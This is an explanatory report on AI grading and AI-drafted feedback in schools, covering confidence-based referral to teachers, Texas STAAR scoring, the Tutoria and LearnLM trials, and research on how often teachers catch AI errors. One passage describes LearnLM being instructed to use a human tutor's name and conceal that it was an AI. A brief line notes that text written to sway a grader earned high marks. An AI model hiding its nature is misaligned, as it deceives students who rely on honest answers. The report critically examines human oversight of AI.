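| Scoring model | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-6 Astra |
| Sign of doubt | Spread of ten repeated marks | Unexpected pattern of marks | Model's own review flags |
| R² with nothing referred | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Share of marking accepted | 84.1% | 21% to 80% | 62.8% |
| R² on the accepted work | 0.49 | 0.96 to 0.72 | 0.98 |

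The 2024 system is the clearest example of how repeated marks can agree and still be wrong. It accepted an exam if its ten sets of marks were close together. This let through 84.1% of the exams, but agreement with the assistants' marks was barely better on those than on all the exams. If the software left a line out of its description of a student's diagram, for example, the scoring model would read the same faulty description ten times and could give the same low mark each time. On a question that asked for a diagram of an aircraft engine's cycle, R² was 0.003, so the AI's marks were almost unrelated to the assistants'.

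The 2025 system used item-response theory, a method from test design, to look for marks that didn't fit. It estimates each student's ability and each item's difficulty, and from those the chance that the student meets the criterion:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. Suppose a strong student has an ability of 1, an easy item has a difficulty of −1, and *a* is 1.5. The expected result is 0.95. If the AI judges that the student met only 20% of the criterion, the gap is 0.75, and a system with a limit of 0.5 would send that mark to a person. This method can catch errors that the AI makes on every run, which comparing repeated runs can't. But the estimates come from the AI's own marks, and the method will also flag a strong student who really did make a mistake. It may also miss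 a wrong mark that is close to the expected result.

The R² of 0.96 came from accepting only 21% of the decisions. At that setting, the system accepted only decisions to award credit, so a person would have to make every decision to refuse credit. The system also set aside any part of the exam on which the AI had given zero for everything, on the assumption that the student had skipped it, but the assistants had given some credit for 43% of those parts.

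### What a better grader leaves for the teacher

GPT-6 Astra graded the whole exam without referring anything to a person, and agreement was about as high as the 2025 system reached on the minority of decisions it accepted at its strictest settings. On the diagram question, R² rose to 0.80. Kortemeyer can't say how much of the improvement came from the model, because the rubric and the way of reading the pages also changed. A school choosing a product would get all three together anyway.

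The 2026 system nevertheless referred 37.2% of the work to the teacher, compared with 15.9% for the 2024 system. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that a system is poor at detecting its own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra flagged parts with illegible writing, conflicting final answers, missing pages or a rubric that could reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. Kortemeyer couldn't see exactly how the model selected parts to flag, and teachers had no threshold to adjust.

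Better models should reduce the number of answers a teacher needs to see, but they also make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a check sends the teacher 75% of wrong grades and 10% of right ones. If the grader gets 20 of the 150 homework answers wrong, the teacher reads about 28 answers, and 15 of the grades need correcting. If a better grader gets only four wrong, the teacher reads about 18 answers, and only three of the grades need correcting. Most of the grades sent to the teacher are then correct, just as most struggle alerts are false alarms when few students are stuck.

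For homework, then, it seems reasonable for a teacher with a grader this good to read the flagged answers and a few others. Korthals and colleagues go further and suggest, based on a follow-up analysis with GPT-5, that large reasoning models may remove the need for human review altogether. The physics exam study doesn't settle whether that is true for marks that count. R² can be high even if a grader gives everyone half the marks they deserve, though GPT-6 Astra's totals were only about 1.7 points higher than the assistants' on an exam worth 69.5. Opposite errors on different criteria can also cancel out in a total. The study didn't measure how often individual students got badly wrong marks, and nobody re-marked the exams to check whether the AI or the assistants were right when they disagreed.

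Some of those disagreements are probably about what deserves credit. One marker may accept an answer that skips a step another marker would require. The teacher can settle that once in the rubric, before the AI grades anything, instead of correcting the same decision on 30 papers. The Belgian team learned this from a grading key that gave four of ten points for "factoring correctly". The model awarded those points for any factorisation, even one that didn't help to solve the problem.

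### When confidence is misplaced

A confidence score reflects how a grader did on earlier answers, but a new exam may differ. When the Stockholm team set CHiLLER's temperature on earlier years of the same course, the grader was overconfident on the 2025 exam. The teacher could not have seen this on screen, because the software would just have referred fewer answers. The remedy is to mark some answers from each new exam by hand and reset the temperature. Even then, three large errors had confidence above 0.50, and one above 0.60. Raikote and colleagues also found that text written to sway the grader could earn a high mark with high confidence.

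Checking a few randomly chosen accepted marks can catch mistakes the grader made with high confidence, but only if they are common. If 20% of the accepted marks are wrong, a sample of ten will include at least one wrong mark about nine times in ten. If 2% are wrong, the sample will probably include none. A teacher can therefore use a small sample to find out that a grader is making many mistakes on a new topic, but not to find the two or three students who got an unfair mark.

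### Texas's state tests

Texas routes answers by confidence on a far larger scale. Its state exams, known as STAAR, include written answers in reading, science and social studies. A redesign gave them six to seven times as many open-ended questions. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. An automated engine now does most of the first scoring. The engine, which is not a chatbot, is trained on about 3,000 answers that people have scored twice, and state officials say it doesn't change between one student's answer and the next.

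The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out the rules. The engine scores every answer written in English, and at least 25% of answers in each grade and subject then go to trained human scorers. The agency uses these second scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period. Human scorers also get two kinds of answer that the engine may not handle well:

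- **Low-confidence answers**, which are often on the border between two scores.
- **Unusual answers**, such as those that are blank or very short, are in another language, mostly copy the reading passage, seem off topic, or use words that were absent from the engine's training examples.

If a person scores an answer, that score is final. People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests. The document doesn't break down the 25% into doubtful answers and routine checks. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, October 2026) described the same arrangement, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores.

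Before using the engine on a question, the agency requires it to match human scorers as often as they match each other and to give a similar spread of scores. Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), a summary for schools, says that the engine met the first standard on answers from spring 2023 that only people had originally scored. The state's report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine did poorly on the answers it marked as low-confidence, which is a good sign for the routing because those answers went to people.

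School districts objected soon after the engine came into use, when the number of students scoring zero on writing questions jumped. State officials gave other reasons for the low scores, including the many students retaking the exam. Not all district leaders were convinced, and some arranged to review tests with a score of zero, according to the San Antonio Report. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores Dallas challenged went up.

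A district can ask for a person to rescore an answer, on its own initiative or for a parent. The district pays a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that more districts had learned about the process and decided they needed to use it. The low total in the first year therefore probably reflects districts' limited awareness of the process more than the quality of the scores.

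In 2026 more than 13,300 scores went up, about one for every five rescoring requests. The engine had originally given 58% of those scores, and people had given the other 42%. Since the engine scores roughly three-quarters of all answers, its scores were underrepresented among those that rose. This doesn't show that the engine is more accurate than people, because the human scorers get the borderline answers, and a second reader is more likely to change a borderline score. Districts also choose which scores to challenge, and presumably pick those they expect to rise.

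The agency argues that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. Districts could reasonably reply that a good average level of agreement doesn't help a student whose score was wrong, and that correcting it shouldn't depend on whether someone at the district office thought to request a rescore. The routine second scores are better evidence than the rescores of how often the engine is wrong when it is confident, because nobody chose those answers in the hope of a higher score.

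## Teachers checking AI-written comments before students see them

An automated grader can calculate a probability for every mark and send the doubtful ones to the teacher. Comments are harder to sort this way. Two teachers may write good but quite different comments on the same answer, so there is no single right version for the software to assign a probability to. Many tools therefore show the teacher every draft and wait for the teacher to approve, edit or replace it.

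### Approve, edit or rewrite

Tutoria, a platform that works with Moodle and Google Classroom, lets teachers check AI-written comments on short written answers before students see them. Suppose a chemistry student writes that elements in the same column of the periodic table react alike because they have the same number of electrons. The teacher reads the answer and tags all or part of it as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The software then prompts a language model with the question, the answer and the tag to generate a comment that praises what is right or points towards a better answer. If the tag is "partly correct", the draft might include a hint to think about the outer electrons only. The teacher can send the draft as it is, change it or start again.

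Because the teacher judges each answer before seeing the AI's draft comment, a fluent draft is less likely to make a wrong answer look right. But the teacher still has to read every answer, so the AI saves only the time spent writing comments.

In a live chat, the AI usually writes the first draft. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on Eedi, a maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use. When a student got the first multiple-choice question in a unit wrong, the platform alerted a group of tutors on call, and one of them opened a chat. The tutor wrote every message in some chats, while in others LearnLM drafted each one using the question, the student's wrong answer and a description of the misconception that usually leads to it. The tutor had to revise each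 draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves, while the student waited for the reply.

### What teachers changed in Tutoria

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, from March 2026, analyses 1,349 feedback drafts that Tutoria produced for 117 teachers. The teachers sent 1,050 (77.8%) unchanged. Just under half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the 10% who edited most changed about two-thirds of theirs.

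Teachers handled an average of 11.5 drafts, but the spread was so wide that at least one must have handled more than 140, and many others only a few. The label "never edits" is therefore weak evidence of a teacher's habits if the teacher saw few drafts. For example, a teacher who changes one draft in five, and who saw only three, has about an even chance of appearing in the log as someone who never edits.

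The figures also mix different settings. Some of the drafts came from high-school chemistry classes in Brazil, some from an experiment in which university instructors commented on answers in introductory computer science, and some from extracurricular work by computer science students. So 77.8% is not an estimate for schoolteachers. Someone taking part in an experiment may read more carefully than a teacher marking homework late at night, or may care less because the students are not their own. The platform also changed its language model partway through, from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, both now well behind the best models.

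Length was one reason teachers edited drafts. The drafts they changed averaged 48 words before editing and 41 after, while those they left alone averaged 42. The meaning usually stayed close to the original, so most edits seem to have been cuts and rewording.

The researchers also sorted the comments by type. A "corrective" comment says whether the answer is right, or gives the right answer, with little explanation. A "high-information" comment adds an explanation, a strategy or a question to think about. Among the 177 distinct drafts that teachers revised, the high-information share fell from 60% to 48%, while the corrective share rose only from 40% to 44%. Another 13 comments ended up as little more than praise or criticism, which accounts for most of the remaining difference. These shifts are small, and only one person coded each comment in the main round, so a second coder might have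 classified some comments differently.

If software could predict which draft comments a teacher would want to change, it could show the teacher only those and send the rest directly to students. The researchers trained three kinds of model to do this from the text of the draft alone. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen edited draft above a randomly chosen unedited one, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best model reached 0.75, but with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.77, so it may be barely better than guessing for teachers who were not in its training data.

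Including the student's answer, which these models did not use, might improve the predictions. The model would still predict which comments teachers change rather than which are wrong, and teachers may change a long comment that is right and send a short one that is wrong. A teacher may also leave a draft unchanged because it is good or because they did not read it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need an experiment that deliberately adds mistakes to drafts.

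### Supervising LearnLM in a live chat

The Eedi trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts as written. The more widely quoted figure of 76.4% includes drafts where the tutor changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or replace an emoji. The typical edit changed 59 characters.

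Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. LearnLM was instructed to teach by questioning, and it tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer. One tutor imitated the usual reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone. Tutors thought the emojis looked fake, and they liked to greet students they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. The paper's main text presents pacing and tone as the two primary reasons, but its appendix shows that more edits (33.6%) made a message clearer than changed its tone, either by clarifying facts or by clarifying how the message related to the problem. In one chat about reading a graph, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you in this context", and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class.

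The LearnLM team reports factual errors in five drafts, or 0.1% of the total, and no harmful content. Three of the five got a detail of the problem or the student's choice wrong. For instance, one told a student who had picked "Impossible" that they had picked "Certain". Of the other two, one accepted 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and one included a word in Chinese.

However, tutors found these errors when they reviewed the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so any wrong message they had approved during the chat would not have been counted. Tutors caught five errors, but the trial doesn't show how many they missed. The true number may still be low, because the questions had definite answers and LearnLM received the correct explanation with each one. The team points out that LearnLM would have much less information to rely on in history or literature.

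### What the students learned

The trial randomly assigned 91 students to get a short pre-written hint after a mistake and 74 to get a tutor. Before each of the 74 students' chats, a second randomisation determined whether the tutor would write alone or check LearnLM's drafts. The table gives the estimated success rate after each kind of help, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

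| | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| Got at least one question right after the help | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

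Students who chatted with either kind of tutor were clearly more likely to fix their mistake than students who read a hint. This is an easy test, because they had just spent several minutes discussing the same question and had only three options left. Performance on the next topic is a better test, and there students who had supervised LearnLM chats did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had tutors alone. In a class of 30, that would mean between one and two more students getting the question right. The interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the data are also consistent with no advantage or a slight disadvantage. The estimated probability that LearnLM did better is 93.6%. Its 10.1-point lead over the pre-written hints is much more certain, with an interval of 4.6 to 15.4.

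Eedi announced the result under a headline saying that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms human only support", a firmer claim than that interval allows. The company's newsletter, *AI in education 7 five things I learned*, was more careful and called the trial "a small first study". FutureEd's *From the Field* went further and suggested, based on the results, that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own. The trial didn't test this, because students only chatted with LearnLM while a tutor was checking. Nobody knows what would have happened if the platform had sent the original versions of the 926 drafts that tutors changed.

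The study also doesn't show what a class teacher could do. The supervisors were remote tutors with no lesson to run, and six of them later took part in a simulation of how many chats they could manage. They handled an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM's drafts and 2.3 without. Each chat took longer with the drafts (5.1 minutes compared with 3.9), so the estimated number of chats per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. A class of 30 students could have far more than 3.5 chats open at once.

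Google built the model and Eedi runs the platform, and staff from both carried out the trial. They were open about much of it, including the wide interval and the full instructions to the model. But they also chose the outcome measures, which all came from students' answers to Eedi's own questions within a day of the help. The trial may have understated LearnLM's effect, because three of the five tutors the team interviewed said they had learned from its questions and could have used them when tutoring alone.

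The registration of a larger trial in UK classrooms, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, criticises most published evaluations for relying on user satisfaction or short laboratory tasks. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the new trial uses a standardised test and examines whether giving the model more information about each student makes a difference. A tutor again reviews every message. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026.

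### Does editing improve the comment?

Teachers can add information that was unavailable to the model. A Tutoria teacher who suspected copying left an answer marked correct but replaced the encouragement with a warning about plagiarism. Another rewrote an English comment in Portuguese. An Eedi tutor could tell from a student's replies that one more question would end the conversation. Better software could do some of this, for example by fixing the language or passing on a record of earlier chats, but it would still not detect that a student had copied from a neighbour.

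But some edits made the comments less helpful. One Tutoria draft began by congratulating a student on a correct point, and the teacher replaced it with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." The teacher may well have been right about the quality, but the new comment didn't tell the student what was missing. Teachers can also be wrong about how people learn. *Understanding Teacher Revisions* gives the example of "learning styles", the persistent myth that each student learns best through a preferred channel such as pictures or sound.

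A shorter comment isn't necessarily worse, though. An explanation can do the student's thinking for them if it is too detailed, or leave them stuck if it is too brief. Researchers call this the assistance dilemma, and language models tend to give too much detail. *Understanding Teacher Revisions* cites an earlier study in which data science students found AI feedback helpful but could lose track of the task when the feedback was too detailed.

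The pacing edits at Eedi raise the same problem. In one case, LearnLM asked a student who had chosen the right option to explain why it was right. The tutor deleted the question and supplied the explanation. This was considerate if the student had understood, but if the student had guessed, it removed the one message likely to reveal that. Some of these edits may have reduced LearnLM's advantage on the next topic, if that advantage is real and came from its persistent questions. Or they may have kept students in the chat long enough to learn anything.

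An experiment could test whether teachers' edits help students by randomly sending each student either the AI's original comments or the teacher's edited version. The Tutoria researchers call for classroom experiments of this kind, but neither they nor the LearnLM team ran one. The closest evidence compares feedback from teachers and AI together with feedback from either alone. *Understanding Teacher Revisions* cites a study of second-language writing in which combined feedback improved coherence and grammar more than feedback from one source. But combined feedback may help because students get more comments, which wouldn't show that they benefit when a teacher corrects the AI's comments.

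A university experiment suggests that AI-drafted comments may matter most where the teacher would otherwise have written nothing. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, studied 11 teaching assistants and 88 students on a machine learning course at Princeton. The assistants had to grade every answer, but comments were optional. For a random half of the answers, the software showed the assistant an AI-drafted comment after they had graded the answer. Assistants commented on about 32% of the answers that came with a draft and 22% of those that didn't.

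Assistants spent about ten seconds longer per answer on the comment stage when they had an AI draft, partly because they wrote more comments. Course experts compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with the same score, without knowing which comment came from the AI condition. They preferred the AI-condition comment in 65 pairs and the other in four, mostly because the AI-condition comment was more specific. Their preferences were usually mild, and students rated the two kinds equally useful. On 3.9% of the answers, the draft also served as a check on grading by making the assistant think the grade should have been lower.

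The share of comments that used the draft fell from 60% on the first assignment of the semester to 34% on the last. One assistant said they had stopped reading the drafts near the end because the grading just had to get done. Ignoring a draft is harmless when the alternative is no comment, but in Tutoria, a teacher who just wanted to finish grading would probably send the draft without reading it.

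One remedy is to reverse the order. Glessmer (2026) discusses a proposal in which a teaching assistant drafts the comment, an AI suggests improvements and the teaching assistant revises it before the student sees it. The comment then starts from the teaching assistant's own reading of the work. Glessmer doubts that this solves everything, because teaching assistants may react to AI criticism just as students do. Reversing the order also removes the main attraction of AI drafts for a busy teacher, which is not having to write comments from scratch.

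Software can also inspect the drafts before the teacher does. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) describes an automated reviewer that rates AI comments on 16 dimensions, including factual accuracy. Its ratings on the subtler dimensions matched those of human experts only to a limited extent until the researchers trained it on human-labelled examples. They recommend using it to screen drafts and support teachers, and warn against using it to replace a teacher's judgement of the context.

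### What students are told about the author

Before the Eedi trial, the researchers told students that their tutors might use AI support. During the trial, the chat looked the same whether a tutor was writing alone or checking LearnLM's drafts. The team's instructions gave the model a tutor's name, such as Claire, told it not to let students know it was a bot, and banned the words "bot" and "AI". A sample reply to rude students asked them to remember that "you are speaking to a real person". This was partly true, because a person approved every message. But if a student sincerely asked whether Claire was a computer, they would have relied on the tutor to replace an evasive draft with an honest answer.

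One practical reason not to disclose that an AI wrote a comment is that students think less of the comment once they know. Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, asked 472 university students to rate comments by people and by AI, before and after revealing which were which. After the reveal, ratings of the AI's comments fell and students' preference for human comments grew. The pattern held across genders, subjects and levels of study. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) adds that the fall was especially marked in ratings of how genuine the comments seemed. The wording hadn't changed, so the students were reacting to the source. That reaction can be reasonable, since a compliment means more from someone who has read the essay and could have withheld it.

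Trust in the teacher may fall too. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI.

Hiding that feedback came from an AI can be worse than disclosing it if students don't believe the cover story. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 adults an online coding tutorial for beginners. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told a third of the participants that it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed this spent longer on the tasks than participants who knew the feedback was from an AI and had waited just as long for it, although the difference narrowly missed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. The 46% of the misled group who didn't believe it wrote simpler programs and spent less time than participants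 who had been told the truth.

Participants were not randomly assigned to be suspicious, and people who doubt what they are told may also try less hard at online tasks. The two halves of the group had similar coding experience, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. In a school, unlike on an anonymous website, students know how their teacher writes. That might make a comment under the teacher's name more believable, or make a sudden run of polished paragraphs easier to spot.

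Explaining the software to students slightly improves their view of its accuracy. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, ran an experiment with 155 students on an introductory university computing course. An AI graded everyone's short explanations of code. The researchers also told half of the students how they had tested it, how accurate it had been on each question and that it sometimes made mistakes. Those students rated its grading as more accurate than the others did (0.90 against 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2), but they were no more willing to have it grade their exams. They had also read that the grader was about as accurate as a person and been quizzed on what they read, so some may just have been repeating this in their ratings.

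Students seem to want to know whether a person has checked the feedback. The nine students whom Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed generally couldn't tell which comments had started as AI drafts, and all nine preferred a person to stay involved. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) report a similar view from the one student they interviewed in Pakistan. This student accepted AI wording if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected comments that a teacher had pasted in unread. For this student, discovering that a teacher had done so secretly would be a reason to go to someone else for help.

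The 13 teachers in the same study disagreed about what to tell students about their use of AI. One always told students, who recognised AI text anyway. Another expected students to dismiss the whole comment as machine-made, but was happy to disclose AI marking that followed a rubric because the method was easy to explain. A third drew the line at welcome notes and personal remarks, which are meant to show that the teacher cares. Farooq and colleagues suggest that teachers say what they checked and changed, since an "AI-generated" label alone doesn't show the work they did. The researchers haven't tested whether students would trust such a statement more.

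Any message telling students that their teacher has checked an AI-written comment would have to be true. Software can easily add "Your teacher has checked this comment" to everything a teacher approves, including a comment approved two seconds after it appeared. A note such as "AI drafted this, and I cut the part about isotopes because we haven't covered them" takes longer to write, but it is hard to write without having read the comment.

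## How many of the AI's mistakes a checking teacher catches

Suppose two teachers each check 100 AI-written comments, 10 of which are wrong. Each teacher edits 20 comments and sends the other 80 unchanged, so the software logs the same acceptance rate for both.

| | First teacher | Second teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments accepted unchanged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong comments fixed | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
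| Good comments changed | 11 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Wrong comments that reach students | 1 | 8 |

The catch rate, the share of the AI's mistakes that the teacher finds, is 90% for the first teacher and 20% for the second. Teachers like either of them could have produced the acceptance rates of about three-quarters in the Tutoria logs and the LearnLM trial. Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which drafts were wrong, and a usage log doesn't record that.

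Ten mistakes in 100 comments is a somewhat pessimistic but plausible rate. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 6.99% of 2,389 AI comments on university statistics exams, even though instructors had given the model the correct answers.

A teacher who overrules the AI more often does not necessarily check better. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each required. When they disagreed with the AI's classification, they were right only 29.4% of the time, though these may have been the hardest questions.

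### How a suggested grade pulls on the teacher's own

Automation bias can lead to omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they adopt a wrong suggestion. A teacher who reads only the answers the software flags risks omission errors, while one who approves its draft grades risks commission errors.

Anchoring is the related tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. It can affect even a teacher who rejects the AI's grade. Suppose the AI gives an answer 5 out of 10 and the teacher raises it to 7, but would have given it 8 without seeing the 5. The student still loses a point, even though the log records a correction.

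Researchers measure this pull with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final grade − first grade) ÷ (suggested grade − first grade)

If the teacher first gives 8, sees the AI's 5 and settles on 7, the weight given to the AI's grade is (7 − 8) ÷ (5 − 8), or about 0.33. A weight of 0 means that the teacher ignored the suggestion, and 1 means that they adopted it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and add that moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well-meant and independent. The harm comes when the suggestion is worse than the teacher's own judgement. Because the formula needs the teacher's own first grade, a teacher who sees the AI's grade before reading the answer can't tell how far it has moved them.

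Rosbach and colleagues tested both biases on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they gave up a correct judgement to follow its wrong advice. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent, and it moved the experts' estimates closer to the AI's. A teacher with 150 answers to mark in an evening is also short of time, although marking is a very different task.

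### Teachers who saw wrong grades on purpose

Very few experiments have shown teachers deliberately wrong AI grades. The largest, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), involved 1,339 teachers in Greece. Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the team wanted to test "the standard reassurance" that a human will check the AI's work.

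Each teacher saw a student's five-part exercise, a list showing which parts were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four parts were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, then asked what grade the work deserved. The table shows the average distance between teachers' grades and the fair grade.

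| | Fair grade | Grade shown | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh version | 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient version | 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference, though that estimate was less precise. The harsh version's effect is small for one exercise, but it disadvantages students whom the AI has already underrated, and underrating was a common error in Korthals and colleagues' tests.

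The size of the gaps under both labels is more striking. Teachers' grades were still well over a point off on average, even though they could practically read the right grade off the list of right and wrong parts. The suggested 5 may have anchored them, but the experiment can't show this because no teacher graded the work without a suggested grade. Some may also have thought that a student with one right answer in five deserved more than 2.

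Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label mainly to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. This explanation is weakly supported, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were younger or more confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

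That experiment measured the size of the remaining error, whereas *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured the share of AI errors that people caught, though for teaching videos rather than students' work. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for every rating, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They told the raters to "verify, don't copy", but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

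The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted as valid, and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught large errors more often than smaller ones. A teacher with those rates would catch about four of the ten wrong comments in the opening example and object to nine of the 90 good ones. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers kept only errors that someone could verify from the video, and the raters had formed their own judgements before they saw the AI's scores.

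### Which mistakes people miss

A much larger experiment outside education helps show what affects the catch rate. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten figures, with the table from the report on screen.

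The catch rate depended heavily on the type of mistake. Participants caught 82% of figures with errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors when spotting them required applying the definitions in the instructions. If marking is similar, a teacher will usually notice that an AI has added up the marks wrongly, but will often miss that it has misapplied the rubric.

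Participants also rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the right one than when they only had to say that a figure was wrong. Those who had to enter corrections let more wrong figures through but objected to fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). For a marking tool, this suggests that flagging a comment as wrong should take no more clicks than approving it. If teachers have to write a replacement before they can reject a comment, they may approve it instead.

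People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no real difference, and neither did showing participants three wrong figures at the start. The latter result suggests that seeing a few early mistakes may not make teachers more careful.

### Grading before seeing the AI's grade

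The countermeasure with the best evidence is to make the teacher decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 student teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded an answer before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. Another saw the recommendation first, and a third got no AI advice.

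Half of the recommendations matched the choices of an expert panel, and half contained a plausible mistake. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

| | Decided first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
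| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, participants who decided first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the AI's advice first did worse. When the advice was good, deciding first did not clearly worsen decisions, though the study was too small to rule out a modest harm. The participants were trainees making teaching decisions, and they saw far more bad advice than a teacher with a decent AI grader would. The result still supports having teachers decide on a mark before seeing the AI's, because this reduces the risk that they will simply adopt its answer.

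In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 real essays, then saw the AI's scores, confidence and explanations and could revise their marks. Because everyone followed the same order, the study can't show whether marking first catches more mistakes than seeing the AI's score first.

A teacher who grades all 150 answers before looking at the AI's grades gets a second opinion but saves no marking time. That may be worthwhile for an end-of-year exam, and for homework the teacher could grade just a sample this way. Tutoria's design is a partial compromise, since the teacher judges the answer first and the AI drafts only the comment.

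### Showing the evidence without the score

Software could instead show the teacher the relevant sentences and let the teacher decide the grade. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) suggests holding back the AI's decision until the end. That removes the score that might anchor the teacher, but the software's choice of sentences can also influence the grade.

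Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same course paper out of 100. The average mark was 73 when a report from a fictitious AI-text detector put the paper's AI content at 7%, and 61 when the figure was 87%. When the 87% report also highlighted four ordinary, formulaic sentences in red and urged the teacher to review them, the average fell to 52. The highlighting made no significant difference to the mark when the report gave a figure of 7%.

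A teacher may have good reason to give less credit for work that a student didn't write, but marks for logical structure also fell, although the argument was identical. An ordinary marking tool would probably have a smaller effect, because the figure here was an accusation rather than a suggested grade and the contrast between 7% and 87% was deliberately extreme. Still, highlighting only the sentences that lost marks could make an answer look worse than it is. It would be fairer to highlight the sentences that earned credit too.

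Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) have registered an experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*. They planned to give about 1,500 school teachers either no AI grade, an AI grade, or the same grade with a short reason and details of the task and rubric. Some of the grades would be deliberately wrong. The experiment should help because it includes teachers who grade without a suggestion, which their Greek study did not, but the registry lists no results. Another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, compares teachers who mark with no AI, an untrained AI or a trained one, and varies the student's name to see whether AI reduces or increases bias.

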